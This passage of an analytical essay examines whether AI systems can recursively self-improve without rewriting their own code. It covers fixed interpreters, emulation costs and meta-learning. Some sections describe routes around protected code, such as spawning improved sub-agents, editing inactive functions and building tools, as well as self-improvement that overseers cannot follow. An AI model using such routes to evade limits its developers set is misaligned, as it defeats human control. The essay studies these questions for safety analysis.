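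A commenter on this part of the essay was willing to believe that a human brain could learn to modify itself safely, but thought Cannell had no grounds for the claim about learning systems in general. He argued that any universal learner would first have to learn to represent itself and then learn to improve itself, and that being able to do so in principle doesn't mean it will. The objection is mainly to premise 3, since a system could acquire some better ways of thinking by luck or from a teacher and still not know how to look for more.

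An Intel 486, a processor from 1989, could not finish some calculations within anyone's lifetime, but Cannell noted that this doesn't rule out its being a universal computer. Similarly, a brain may be a universal learner even if it fails to learn some things. That seems right, but it also means that universality doesn't guarantee that a learner will ever learn the thing that matters.

The same commenter gave another reason the fixed part could matter. Learning largely consists of finding compact descriptions of data, and there is no strong evidence that brains do this as well as possible. If a better general method exists, a mind that used it would learn more from the same experience, and Yudkowsky would be right about the importance of algorithms. Cannell replied that, besides compressing data, effective learners ignore patterns that are random or useless. This doesn't really answer the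 point, because a better method of deciding what to ignore would also be an advantage. A system with a fixed learning algorithm might keep improving and still fall behind one that could replace its algorithm.

### Whether the improvements keep coming

A system can also learn bad learning habits. Another commenter on Cannell's essay imagined someone who adapts to a change in their surroundings, is badly punished when the change reverses, and so might learn not to adapt next time. The workshop program could also learn not to adapt if customers changed their habits for a week and then changed back, which would make it worse at improving itself.

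Early AI research gives a more general reason to doubt premise 3. Hall wrote that researchers had tried for half a century to build programs that learned without limit, and that all of the programs had eventually stopped making progress. Many researchers came to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". EURISKO and its predecessor AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts, came closest to the kind of learning they wanted.

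Hall replied that evolution faces the same difficulty. It searches for useful changes and builds on what it finds, and the number of possible changes grows as organisms become more complicated. If that always brought a search to a halt, life should have stopped at single cells. Hall inferred that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might one day copy, but he couldn't say how evolution does this. Evolution has also worked with a nearly constant interpreter, because almost all living things translate genes into proteins by the same code. But it took billions of years.

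Some kinds of improvement have a known limit. Sorting 1,000 jobs by swapping neighbours can take about 500,000 comparisons. A system that learned to sort short lists and merge them would need fewer than 9,000, a large gain with no change to its interpreter. But little further gain is possible, because no method based on comparing pairs can guarantee to finish in fewer than about 8,500. Some sceptics suspect that thinking in general is like this, with each gain harder to achieve than the last. If so, premise 3 would hold for a while and then fail, whether or not the system rewrote its own code.

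Turchin expects the returns at each level of self-improvement to fall off logarithmically, but thinks that gains at different levels could multiply. Doubling performance at each of three levels would then give an eightfold gain, while a system confined to one level would only double its performance. Access to more levels is therefore valuable but not necessary. Turchin also suggests that AGI might reach at least a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement.

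The system's way of judging improvements can also limit them. Suppose the workshop program scores each rule by the number of late jobs in last month's records. Once it has a rule with no late jobs, it can't recognise a better one, even one that would leave two hours free every afternoon. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes research on this problem in AI agents that edit their own code. Alex Iacob, a PhD student on the team, said that such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". The team's solution is to improve the test along with the agent. This limit on self-improvement is another objection to premise 3, but rewriting code would not remove it, because the agents that stalled were already rewriting theirs.

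### Hanson on content and architecture

If most of a mind's ability comes from what it knows, a system that can change only what it has learned loses little. Hanson defended a view of this kind in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, drawing on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO. Lenat concluded that EURISKO had stalled mainly because it knew too little, and went on to found Cyc, a project to enter a vast number of everyday facts and rules by hand. Hanson agreed that researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a mind, and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they started with so little knowledge.

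Knowledge can speed up learning without any change of architecture. In a simple case of premise 3, someone who knows a thousand words of French can often work out a new one from the sentence around it, while a beginner has to look up every word.

Hanson's argument supports the idea that improvement can continue through learning, but it suggests that the improvement would be gradual rather than an intelligence explosion. If ability comes from many separate pieces of content, a system has to acquire them one by one, and no single discovery is likely to put it far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later account of a scenario Hanson doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in an AI's architecture and applies it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would be influenced by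 examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

Cyc was a poor example for Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, lists it among the disagreements that are easy to settle now. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was not a promising approach, and hardly anyone today expects to reach AGI by entering facts by hand.

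But the failure of Cyc counts mainly against entering content by hand. Cannell thought that the success of deep learning supported Hanson, because fairly simple learning algorithms had done so well with enough data and computing power. Neural networks did acquire enormous amounts of content this way, but only because researchers had found network designs and training methods that worked at that scale, which are changes in architecture and in the learning rule. Hanson seems to have been right that content matters a great deal, but it is less clear that architecture matters as little as he thought.

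### Routes around protected code

The arguments so far concern a system that improves what it has learned, but a system that can't change its own code has other options. In *Self-improvement without self-modification* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI could improve itself recursively without access to all of its code, by creating sub-agents or modifying only part of itself.

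A sub-agent is a separate program that works on the system's behalf. If the workshop program couldn't edit its own planner, it could write a second planner, send it the list of jobs and pass on the schedule it returned. The workshop would then be running on the new planner, even with the original code intact. If that planner wrote a better one, and so on, the process could be recursive even though no program in the chain had edited itself.

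Partial modification can cover much of a program. A commenter in the online discussion *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* pointed out that a program on an ordinary computer should be able to change any function that isn't in its call chain, which is the set of functions that have started running but not yet finished. For instance, the workshop program could replace its sorting routine overnight, when nothing was using it.

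A comment in the same discussion distinguished the depth of an improvement process from its sophistication. Depth is how far into the substrate the process can reach, from source code down to logic gates and even physics. Armstrong's routes limit depth but don't obviously limit sophistication, so they are good evidence against the claim that a system must rewrite its own low-level code. They are weaker evidence that learned representations are enough, because a sub-agent is new code and might run on a different interpreter or chip. Premise 4 would then be true of the original system but not of the sub-agent doing the thinking.

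Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even if designers gave a system a "revulsion" to changing its own machine code, it would still have reason to seek the same gains by another route, such as building other, improved systems.

It is debatable whether a system that hands its work to a better one has improved *itself*. The same doubt applies to a system that rewrites its own code, since after enough rounds it may have replaced nearly every original line.

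## The case that the line between code and representation is not the one that matters

Whether a system has rewritten its code depends on which parts of it count as code, and that is often hard to say. In the post that began the LessWrong discussion of a self-improvement hierarchy, the author called the idea of an AI rewriting its source code "poorly defined", because many programming languages blur the difference between code and data. The author also thought such rewriting unlikely. Programmers already write programs that modify themselves, but without giving the program a text file of its own source. They could give a LISP program a pointer to the list it is running from, or write Perl code that finds its own functions in a table and replaces them. A program in the logic language Prolog can add rules to itself while it runs.

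The author then imagined four logic programs. The first can rewrite only its facts, the second can also add rules, the third can also delete rules, and the fourth can also rewrite its logic. Do they differ in their power to improve themselves, or are they like programming languages, nearly all of which can compute the same things?

Suppose the workshop program contains these two lines, in simplified Prolog:

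```
preferred(shortest).
goes_first(Job) :- preferred(P), top_job_by(P, Job).
```

The upper line is a fact, and the lower line is a rule that the job ranked first by the preferred property goes first. A program that can rewrite only facts can change `shortest` to `earliest_due`, and the table will then go ahead of the chair. It couldn't make this change if its programmers had written "the shortest job goes first" into the rule itself.

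Such a program's abilities therefore depend on its fixed rules, and some fixed rules allow a great deal. They can describe how to use other rules that the program stores as facts. To show that something is true, the program finds a stored rule with that conclusion, then shows that each of the rule's conditions holds. Prolog programmers can write this in about three lines. A program with those lines can add, delete or replace any stored rule by changing only its facts.

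In ordinary logic, a new rule never cancels an old conclusion, so a program that can add rules but not delete them may be unable to replace an old rule. If a program began with "the shortest job goes first" and added "the job due soonest goes first", it would conclude that both the chair, which is the shortest job, and the table, which is due soonest, go first. It needs to delete the old rule, unless the programmers attached a condition to it such as "unless retired".

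A program that rewrites its logic changes how it draws conclusions. For example, it might give each statement a probability instead of treating it as true or false. But a program with a fixed logic can store probabilities as numbers and write rules for combining them, so it can reach the same conclusions, though perhaps slowly. With suitable fixed rules and unlimited time and memory, the four programs can compute the same things. The practical difference is mostly speed, which a reply to the post proposed to measure as an "emulation penalty".

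The author also questioned the word "recursive". In LISP, two functions, `f` and `g`, may do nothing except call each other. Neither calls itself, but the calls continue until the computer runs out of space. Two AIs could be in a similar position if each could modify the other but not itself. Each might improve the other's code to get better help with its own tasks. Both may keep getting better without changing their own code, but if the two count as one system, that system has rewritten itself.

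### Getting better at getting better

Another test of the pair is whether each AI's edits make the other a better editor. If they do, the exchange can build on itself, but it probably can't if they only make the other AI better at a task like bookkeeping. The test is the same whether the edits are to a Python file, a set of weights or a page of notes.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, wrote that a recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better". He ranked this above two other kinds of change. A polymorphic virus modifies itself without improving. A genetic algorithm improves a program's settings by breeding many versions and keeping those that score best on a fixed test, but the breeding procedure does not improve. Yampolskiy expected gains of this second kind to shrink once the system had found the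 easy ones, much as a self-optimizing compiler soon runs out of improvements to make.

Yampolskiy's phrase doesn't mention code, but he expected a recursive system to replace its original algorithm completely, perhaps several times. He thought the system would need new algorithms to get better at improving itself. Designing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory wouldn't.

He suggested that RSI stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement" instead of "recursive self-improvement", to avoid the puzzle of what "self" refers to once a system has replaced most of its code. That puts code back into the definition, but he also allowed for "indirect" self-improvement by several AI systems working together, which would cover the two AIs that improve each other.

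Recent surveys mostly leave code out of the definition. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one step of improvement as:

*X*(new) = *I*(*X*, Φ)

In a self-improving system, an improver can use feedback to change the weights, the scaffold, the tasks the agent practises on, or the improver itself. A series of ever stronger agents is not evidence of a stronger improver, because the same unchanged improver may have produced them all.

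A fairer test gives the original improver and the revised one the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what each adds. Liu and colleagues describe such a test of MetaRSI-v1. In the second round, the system gained 7.2 points with a revised improver and 4.9 without the revision. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gain per round shrank in both cases. The improver had become better, so the system meets the criterion. But it doesn't behave like the recursive systems in Yampolskiy, whose improvements should in theory grow larger with time, so a system can improve its improver without causing an intelligence explosion.

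Authors still disagree about what recursive self-improvement requires. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system help modify itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in later work and further improvement. Chen and colleagues define open-ended recursive self-improvement as also changing the criteria or machinery of improvement, without a fixed outside evaluator. Nearly all the papers they survey do not meet that definition.

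### How deep a change goes, and whether the system represents it

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) offers a way to compare self-modification in people and machines. It separates the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criterion the system uses to judge a change.

Suppose a dog hears a bell before each meal. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, the strength *V* of the link between bell and food changes after each meal by:

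Δ*V* = αβ(λ − *V*)

The greatest strength the link can reach is λ, and αβ sets the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2, the link's strength, *V*, rises from 0 to 0.2 after one meal and to 0.36 after two. Koch treats *V* as a local rule and the equation as the mechanism that changes it. Learning about the bell changes only *V*. If the dog also began to learn faster about whistles and lights, that would suggest a change to the mechanism, which Koch calls structural. The deepest change is to the criterion, and in the shallowest case a system acts without changing its local rule, mechanism, or criterion.

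A system could make a structural change by learning or by editing code. But if training gives a network a way of adapting that it then applies unchanged, Koch counts each later use as a local change at most. The learned-learner reading therefore requires a learner that keeps changing how it learns.

Koch's framework also separates how deep a change is from what the system represents about itself. A change is reflexive if a representation of the thing being changed helps cause it, and blind otherwise. Gradient descent is normally blind, while a student who notices that rereading doesn't work and switches to practice tests makes a reflexive change. Deep changes can be blind too. Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on where the system's boundary lies. If an outside program trains a network, the network doesn't modify itself, but the larger system containing both does.

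People can usually describe their goals and strategies much better than they can describe how they recognise a face. But they make mistakes even about their goals and strategies. In one experiment that Koch cites, participants explained choices they had never made. Someone with a complete map of their own brain still couldn't adjust a synapse directly. Engineers can often read and alter the low levels of current AI systems, but that doesn't mean the systems themselves can.

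Koch calls this difference "crossed opacities". It would become a true mirror image only in a machine that used a description of its own low-level workings to change them. A program in 3-LISP, a language from the 1980s, can inspect and act on a representation of its own interpreter, which is a step towards such a machine. Koch presents the idea as a hypothesis and reports no new experiments.

Some writers on LessWrong think the kind of access an AI has to itself matters more than what it changes. They call it "extrospective" self-improvement when an AI studies and retrains a copy of itself, which puts it in much the same position as a human engineer. In the "introspective" kind, which they take to be what Yudkowsky meant, the AI observes and edits its own thinking as it thinks. They expect this kind to have faster feedback and to be harder to monitor. One sceptic asked why it should bring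 larger gains, given that AI has advanced through computing power, human research and experiments, with little help from looking inside the models. The question is fair, since natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding of how it worked.

### Whether the system can reach its improver

A master pianist learns a new piece faster than a beginner, and so has become a better improver, but nobody expects a musical intelligence explosion. A participant in another online debate called this "concentric" self-improvement. The pianist is good at playing, good at learning to play, perhaps good at learning how to learn, and so on for a limited number of levels. If the outermost level adds learning skill *L* at a constant rate *k*, and *L* sets the rate at which playing skill *P* grows, then starting from zero:

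*L* = *kt*  and  d*P*/d*t* = *L*,  so  *P* = ½*kt*²

Doubling the time quadruples the skill, and with another level it would multiply the skill by eight. A skill that improves itself directly can grow exponentially, as in Yudkowsky's example of reinvested interest, and eventually overtake a skill improved through any finite number of levels. Another participant objected that the argument assumed, without evidence, that knowing its own source code gives a system this more powerful kind of growth.

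The workshop program gives the objection some support, since its lists can form a closed loop of edits while the interpreter stays fixed. But the loop includes only what the lists control, and they don't control the interpreter.

Asking whether the improver improves therefore settles part of the dispute, because nobody has to decide whether an edited list is "really" code. The remaining question is whether a system that works only on the levels above its substrate can change or work around every part of its improver that holds it back. If a network learns by gradient descent, then gradient descent is part of its improver, and no change to the weights alters that formula. The network may still learn a second way of learning and come to rely on it. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the fixed part would matter a great deal, while Cannell's suggests that learning could largely make up for it.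 No definition can settle this disagreement, because it is about how such systems would behave.

The parts a system can't change aren't necessarily low-level. A benchmark may be just a file of questions and answers that a developer could replace in a minute, but an agent without permission to edit it can no more change it than it can change its chip. Yampolskiy asked whether some parts, such as the system's goals or the module that checks changes, might need to stay the same from one version to the next, like the stretches of DNA that related species share.

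Letting a system replace its own test raises another problem, because it needs some standard for judging the replacement. Suppose the workshop program could replace its count of late jobs with a score that also rewarded free afternoons. If it uses the old count to approve the switch, the new score's authority still depends on that count. If it uses some other standard, we have to ask where that standard came from. Koch concludes that any guarantee about self-modification is relative to a standard that stays stable while the system makes the judgment.

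### What the definition means for safety

Some proposals for safe AI depend on defining what counts as self-improvement. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come from running on a very large cluster of computers. Such a system would make several safety problems much simpler, but it would lack whatever ability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that would be.

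Developers couldn't get such an agent just by intending to. People can't rewire their brains for arithmetic, so they built calculators. An AI that would prefer to think differently might also build itself a tool, and its developers might need to watch it constantly to notice.

A commenter on Arbital saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI research. The commenter argued that people already design AI with powerful software, and that this software will keep improving until human help no longer adds anything. If developers can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's doesn't make control much harder. The reply was that a neural network under gradient descent can be described as improving itself, but that this doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding what is going on. The self-improvement to avoid was the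 kind that people can't follow with existing methods of inspection and control.

Another commenter described an agent that learns new features, the patterns it picks out in data. It starts with features chosen by its designers and gradually replaces them with better ones, and the commenter thought it might reach AGI this way. The agent could do this under a ban on rewriting code, because its algorithm never has to change. Its improvement would count as recursive if the new features helped it find still better ones. It would remain understandable, as the reply required, only if people could interpret features that nobody designed, and they still can't do that for much of what large neural networks learn.

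## What it costs to run a better program on a fixed interpreter

A fixed interpreter doesn't have to limit which programs a system can run. Alan Turing showed this in the 1930s with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. The machine follows a table of rules. For each combination of its current state and the symbol it is reading, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. Different tasks, such as adding numbers and sorting them, need different tables. But Turing also described a universal machine, whose table never changes. Its tape holds a description of another machine's table, together with that machine's data. The universal machine looks up each rule in the description and carries it out, so it ends with the same result as the machine described.

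A fixed interpreter can be tiny. In 2009 Neary and Woods published a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries. Everything else can go on the tape, including a learning algorithm invented after the table was written. A system that never changes its universal interpreter can therefore still run any algorithm, given enough memory and time.

A fixed interpreter can add considerable running time. Some Turing machines have several tapes, so they can, for example, keep a list on one and a running total on another. *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (Hennie and Stearns, 1966) shows how much longer the same job can take with fewer tapes. A job of *T* steps can take about *T*² steps on one tape, because the machine has to keep moving between distant squares, but it never takes more than about *T* log *T* on two. Ignoring constant factors,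 a job of a million steps could take up to a trillion steps on one tape, but no more than about 20 million on two.

Their two-tape machine keeps the symbol it will use next in a "home" column and slides the other symbols past it. Sliding all of them at every step would again take up to *T*² steps. Instead, the machine divides the tape on each side of home into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, with spare room in each. Most steps move only a few symbols near home. A reshuffle that reaches the tenth area involves about a thousand columns on each side, but it frees enough room to delay the next one of that size by at least 500 steps. Each area therefore adds about the same amount of work per step, and a job of a million steps uses only about 20 areas.

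Hennie and Stearns wanted the bound partly for proofs in which one machine with a fixed number of tapes simulates many others. A system with a fixed interpreter does much the same thing. Looking up the simulated machine's rules adds time to each step, but the amount depends on the size of the rule table, not on how long the program runs.

### Language models as universal computers

A frozen language model could serve as a fixed interpreter, with its prompt as the program. The model alone isn't universal, because it can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that this limit makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external memory to read and write, and found prompts with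 which it simulated a 15-state universal Turing machine without any change to its weights. However, ordinary code handled part of the computation by picking the commands out of the model's text.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without that help by treating the text as a queue. The model reads the first two symbols, adds its output at the far end, and then moves forward by one. If a rule turns *ab* into *d*, the string *abc* becomes *bcd*. Hao Wang proved in 1963 that simple rules like this can carry out any computation. They translated the 15-state machine into 2,027 such rules and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and got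 the same result with Llama 4.

Both results assume that the model always produces its most probable output, so it applies each rule consistently. They also assume that the string can grow without limit. The string grows when the model adds two symbols while removing only one. Only 14 of the 1,857 rules do this, but without them the system would never have more memory than its input takes up.

What a system with a fixed model can compute therefore depends heavily on what surrounds the model. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares several arrangements. If the model can read and write an outside memory, the system is universal. If it can only add one token at a time to the end of a queue, its memory is proportional to the length of its input. If it keeps replacing its text with a short summary, as coding agents do when they run out of room, its memory is constant and it can't check sums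 on arbitrarily long numbers. If the surrounding code can run Python, the system is universal no matter what the model does.

Cui and colleagues also object that many published proofs of universality let the model's context window or numerical precision grow with the task. In their view, such a proof describes a family of larger and larger models rather than the single fixed-size model people use.

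*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. It proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. With a memory and a few simple tools, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, at a slowdown that depends on the size of that machine but not on how long it runs. In tests of three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, doing the operations one at a time with an outside memory raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points on expressions with 30 operations. On short expressions it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

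Mistakes are a serious problem for long computations. A model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 tries. The universality proofs avoid this problem by requiring every step to be correct.

Working in text is also slow. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results confine transformers without written reasoning to TC⁰, a small class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. With unlimited written reasoning, they can simulate any Turing machine, but this can take an enormous amount of text. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) stores the machine's tape as a queue, so going back one symbol means cycling through the whole string, and each step of a machine that uses *s* squares of tape takes on the order of *s* tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation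 with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to *s*ᶜ, where *c* can be as small as one likes if the network is large enough. With a million squares and *c* = ½, each step would take about 1,000 tokens instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) shortens the text further by running the same block of the network several times before each token. Ten runs per token would reduce the 1,000 tokens to 100. This saves text but not computation, since the network still does ten rounds of work for each token. The proof also assumes that the input is already in the model's internal memory in the right arrangement.

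A real computer can jump to any address in its memory, and Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that transformers can simulate such a computer directly, without a Turing machine's tape. A program of *t* steps then needs about *t* log² *t* tokens (400 million for a million steps), or *t* log *t* (20 million) if it never multiplies or divides. Going through a Turing machine takes about *t*² (a trillion). These proofs let the model's width or precision grow slowly with the length of the task, so the objection from Cui and colleagues applies to them too.

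### The emulation penalty

Growth rates leave out constant factors. The emulation penalty, the measure of speed that a commenter on LessWrong proposed, includes them:

emulation penalty = running time of the system's fastest emulation ÷ running time when the machine runs the program directly

A system that can write and run assembly language, a readable form of machine code, has a penalty of 1. The commenter guessed 10 to 100 for a system that can write only in a higher-level language, and billions or more for one that must do all its computation on an external paper tape. People are in that last position, since they can carry out any program with enough paper and patience, but nobody would call that rewiring their brain.

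The commenter wanted to judge a system by its largest slowdown over all possible programs. There may be no largest slowdown, because a slowdown of log *T* keeps growing with the length of the job. But for a system that can access any part of its memory directly, a single number is probably a fair approximation.

When a language model works through a program in text, its speed is much closer to that of a person with pencil and paper than to that of a Python interpreter. Suppose it writes 100 tokens a second and needs 20 for each step. It completes five steps a second, while an ordinary processor completes a billion or more, so the model is at least 200 million times slower. If the same model writes the program in Python and runs it, the program is perhaps 10 to 100 times slower than native code. Two systems with the same frozen model can therefore have very different prospects for self-improvement,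 depending on whether the model can run code.

### When the better program wins anyway

Suppose the workshop program has a built-in method that sorts *n* jobs in *n*² steps. It works out a better one that needs only *n* log₂ *n* steps, but it can't install the new method in machine code and has to run it through an interpreter that takes 100 times as long per step. The two methods take equally long when:

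*n*² = 100 × *n* log₂ *n*,  so  *n* = 100 log₂ *n*

This happens at about *n* = 1,000. In the table, one unit of time is one step of the built-in method.

| Jobs | Built-in method | Better method, interpreted | Better method, machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 66,000 | 660 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 2 billion | 20 million |

With 100 jobs, the better method is nearly seven times slower than the old one. With a million jobs, it is about 500 times faster, and in machine code it would be about 50,000 times faster. At a billion steps a second, the times in the bottom row are about 17 minutes for the old method, two seconds for the better method on the interpreter, and a fiftieth of a second for the better method in machine code.

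So a fixed interpreter doesn't rule out very large gains. But a competitor that could rewrite its own code would run the same method 100 times faster, and it would also search for its next improvement 100 times faster. If computing speed were all that mattered, the competitor would do in a week what took the other system about two years.

A fixed interpreter is a bigger obstacle to improvements that save only a constant proportion of the work. With a 100-fold interpretation penalty, a method that needs a third as many steps as the built-in one would still be about 33 times slower. Five such improvements would multiply to a factor of 243, enough to outweigh the penalty. But the system would remain slower than its original version through the first four, so if it kept only changes that helped immediately, it would never reach the fifth.

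Whether slowdowns accumulate matters a great deal for recursive improvement. Suppose the workshop program uses its rules to write an interpreter for a better rule language, and each layer of interpretation makes programs run 100 times slower. A program in the new language then runs 100 × 100, or 10,000, times slower than machine code. A third layer would make it a million times slower. But when the program replaced `shortest` with `earliest-due`, it added no layer. The interpreter reads the new list as quickly as the old one, and would still do so after a thousand replacements.

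A system can therefore go through any number of generations without increasing the penalty, provided that each replaces the last at the same level. The penalty grows if each generation has to run inside the one before. A compiler can remove layers if the system is allowed to run the compiled code, which is roughly what Andrix had in mind for an AI's learned skills.

### The part that doesn't get faster

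Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, suggests a tighter limit. If a fraction *f* of the running time goes to parts that a system can't change, and it makes everything else *s* times faster, then:

total speedup = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

Say the workshop program spends ten hours a night testing rules, and two of those hours go to built-in operations that it can't change, so *f* is 0.2. Making the rest ten times faster gives a total speedup of about 3.6, and making it 100 times faster gives about 4.8. Even if the rest took no time, the two hours would remain, so the total speedup can never exceed 5.

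Amdahl's law assumes that the fixed parts always do the same amount of work, but a better algorithm can reduce that work. This is how the better method in the sorting example finished 500 times sooner, even though every step ran on an interpreter that the program couldn't change. If the workshop program found a way to choose good rules after testing a tenth as many, it would use the built-in operations about a tenth as often, and the two hours would shrink to about twelve minutes.

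The limit of 5 applies only when the system must use the slow part a fixed number of times. For example, a robot that has to try a new grasp 50 times must wait for its arm to move 50 times. Rewriting machine code wouldn't shorten that wait, so in such cases Amdahl's law is an argument against fast self-improvement in general, not an argument for rewriting low-level code. It does support rewriting low-level code when the slow part is itself software, such as the training code that AI systems have already begun to speed up.

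### Moving a skill down a level

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* gives a practical example of removing a layer. A language model can control a robot by reasoning about each movement, but the operator then pays for that reasoning every time the robot does the job. One recent system of this kind, tested on other tasks, cost an average of $5.73 per attempt. In the paper's experiments, a strong model, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, instead wrote a short Python program for each job, such as placing a phone on a stand. The model could test the program on a simulated two-armed robot and revise it. A program became a permanent skill if it succeeded on at least 95 of 100 new table layouts without a safety violation, and met limits on speed and on how much worse it could do than earlier versions.

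Claude produced seven such skills, covering four of the seven jobs. The researchers ran three of the skills 50 times each on further layouts, with no model involved, and 148 of the 150 runs succeeded. Each finished skill cost between $4.29 and $8.22 to write, but 13 of the 20 attempts failed, and including those brings the cost to $55 per skill. The researchers didn't work out how many uses it would take to recover that cost, because they didn't properly compare the skills with a model controlling the robot directly. They also tested nothing on a real robot.

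Ordinary code now does what the model previously worked out by slow reasoning, and it uses a tiny fraction of the compute. The model did not get better at writing such code, so the part of the system that makes improvements stayed the same.

The skills also depended on a layer the model couldn't change. Each skill controlled the robot through six built-in operations, such as moving an arm to a position, and a fixed planner worked out the path. The planner steered the arm around the table but not around the objects on it. In nine separate campaigns, Claude never produced a passing program for stacking three bowls. Its final programs succeeded on 78 to 95 of the 100 layouts but kept breaking the safety rules. Across all the jobs, most violations involved an object pushed out of the work area.

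In three of the nine campaigns, the researchers gave the model feedback on about three times as many layouts, but the violations continued. The researchers suspect that the cause is either the model's strategies or the fixed layer underneath, and they suggest trying a planner that treats the objects as obstacles. A better program might have avoided the bowls even with the existing planner, by sending the arm through a series of safe positions. If so, the job was possible with the fixed layer, but that layer may have made a good enough program too hard to find.

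### Finding the better program

Universality doesn't help with finding a program. Lewandowski and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. They trained a separate pair of small networks to translate the universal system's symbols into inputs for the random network and to translate its outputs back. With these translations, random networks above a certain size could carry out all 1,857 rules. An untrained network can therefore be as universal as Llama 4, though it is useless for almost everything people do with Llama 4. The researchers conclude that training improves "programmability", which is how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want.

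Even with Llama 4, the researchers had to find the prompt by automated trial and error, using feedback on which rules the model had got wrong. They could give that feedback because they already knew the right output for every rule. A system looking for a better way to learn has no such set of right answers, and it has to begin the search with the learning methods it already has.

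## Whether a fixed learning rule limits what can be learned

Most AI systems look for improvements using a learning rule that people chose, usually some form of gradient descent. By the standard Yudkowsky applied to brains, such a system stays constant as long as its rule does. But it might use that rule to acquire a second, better way of learning, and then do most of its learning that way. The original rule might still limit the system, since that rule had to produce the better one.

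### Learning with fixed weights

A neural network whose weights never change can still learn if it keeps a state from one moment to the next. At each step, it combines its state *h* with the latest input to produce a new state:

*h*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*h*(*t*), input)

The weights determine *f*. Suppose the workshop program includes a network that estimates how long a typical job takes. Its state holds the number of jobs so far and their total hours. After jobs of one, three and five hours, the state is (3, 9), so the network estimates that the next job will take three hours. Its estimates improve as jobs come in, but *f* stays the same. A larger state could hold a more elaborate learning procedure, along with what that procedure had learned so far.

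In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell showed that gradient descent can find a learning procedure without anyone designing it. They trained a network with about 5,000 weights that was recurrent, meaning it passed its state from each step to the next. Each training sequence came from a different quadratic function of two variables. At every step the network received a new pair of inputs and the right answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the answer for the new pair. Because the function changed between sequences, the weights couldn't just store it and had to encode a method for working out a function from examples. After the researchers froze the weights, the network could still learn a new quadratic function from a few dozen examples.

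The outer learning rule here is gradient descent, and the inner rule is the learning procedure that the trained network carries out in its state. The inner rule needed far fewer examples to learn each new function than gradient descent had needed to produce the inner rule.

The same approach works for learning by trial and error, where researchers call it meta-reinforcement learning. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a game with eleven levers and five pulls. One of the first ten levers, which changed from game to game, gave 5 points, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1 point, but the amount identified the best lever, so 0.3 points meant lever three. With its weights frozen, the trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and then the winning one four times, for a little over 20 points. Trying the ordinary levers one by one until finding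 the winner would earn 11 on average. The network had learned a way of exploring that suited this game, whereas a general-purpose method that valued each lever only by the points it gave would not favor returning to the eleventh.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The inner rule can itself be gradient descent. Suppose the workshop took two hours to build one shelf and four hours to build two. The program models the hours as *y* = *wx*, where *x* is the number of shelves, and starts with *w* = 0. Its error is half the mean squared difference between prediction and fact:

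*E* = ½ × average of (*wx* − *y*)²

For these two jobs, the error changes with *w* at a rate of 2.5 × (*w* − 2). With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent therefore gives:

*w*(new) = *w* − 0.2 × 2.5 × (*w* − 2) = *w* − 0.5 × (*w* − 2)

Each step halves the distance to the right answer, so *w* goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2.

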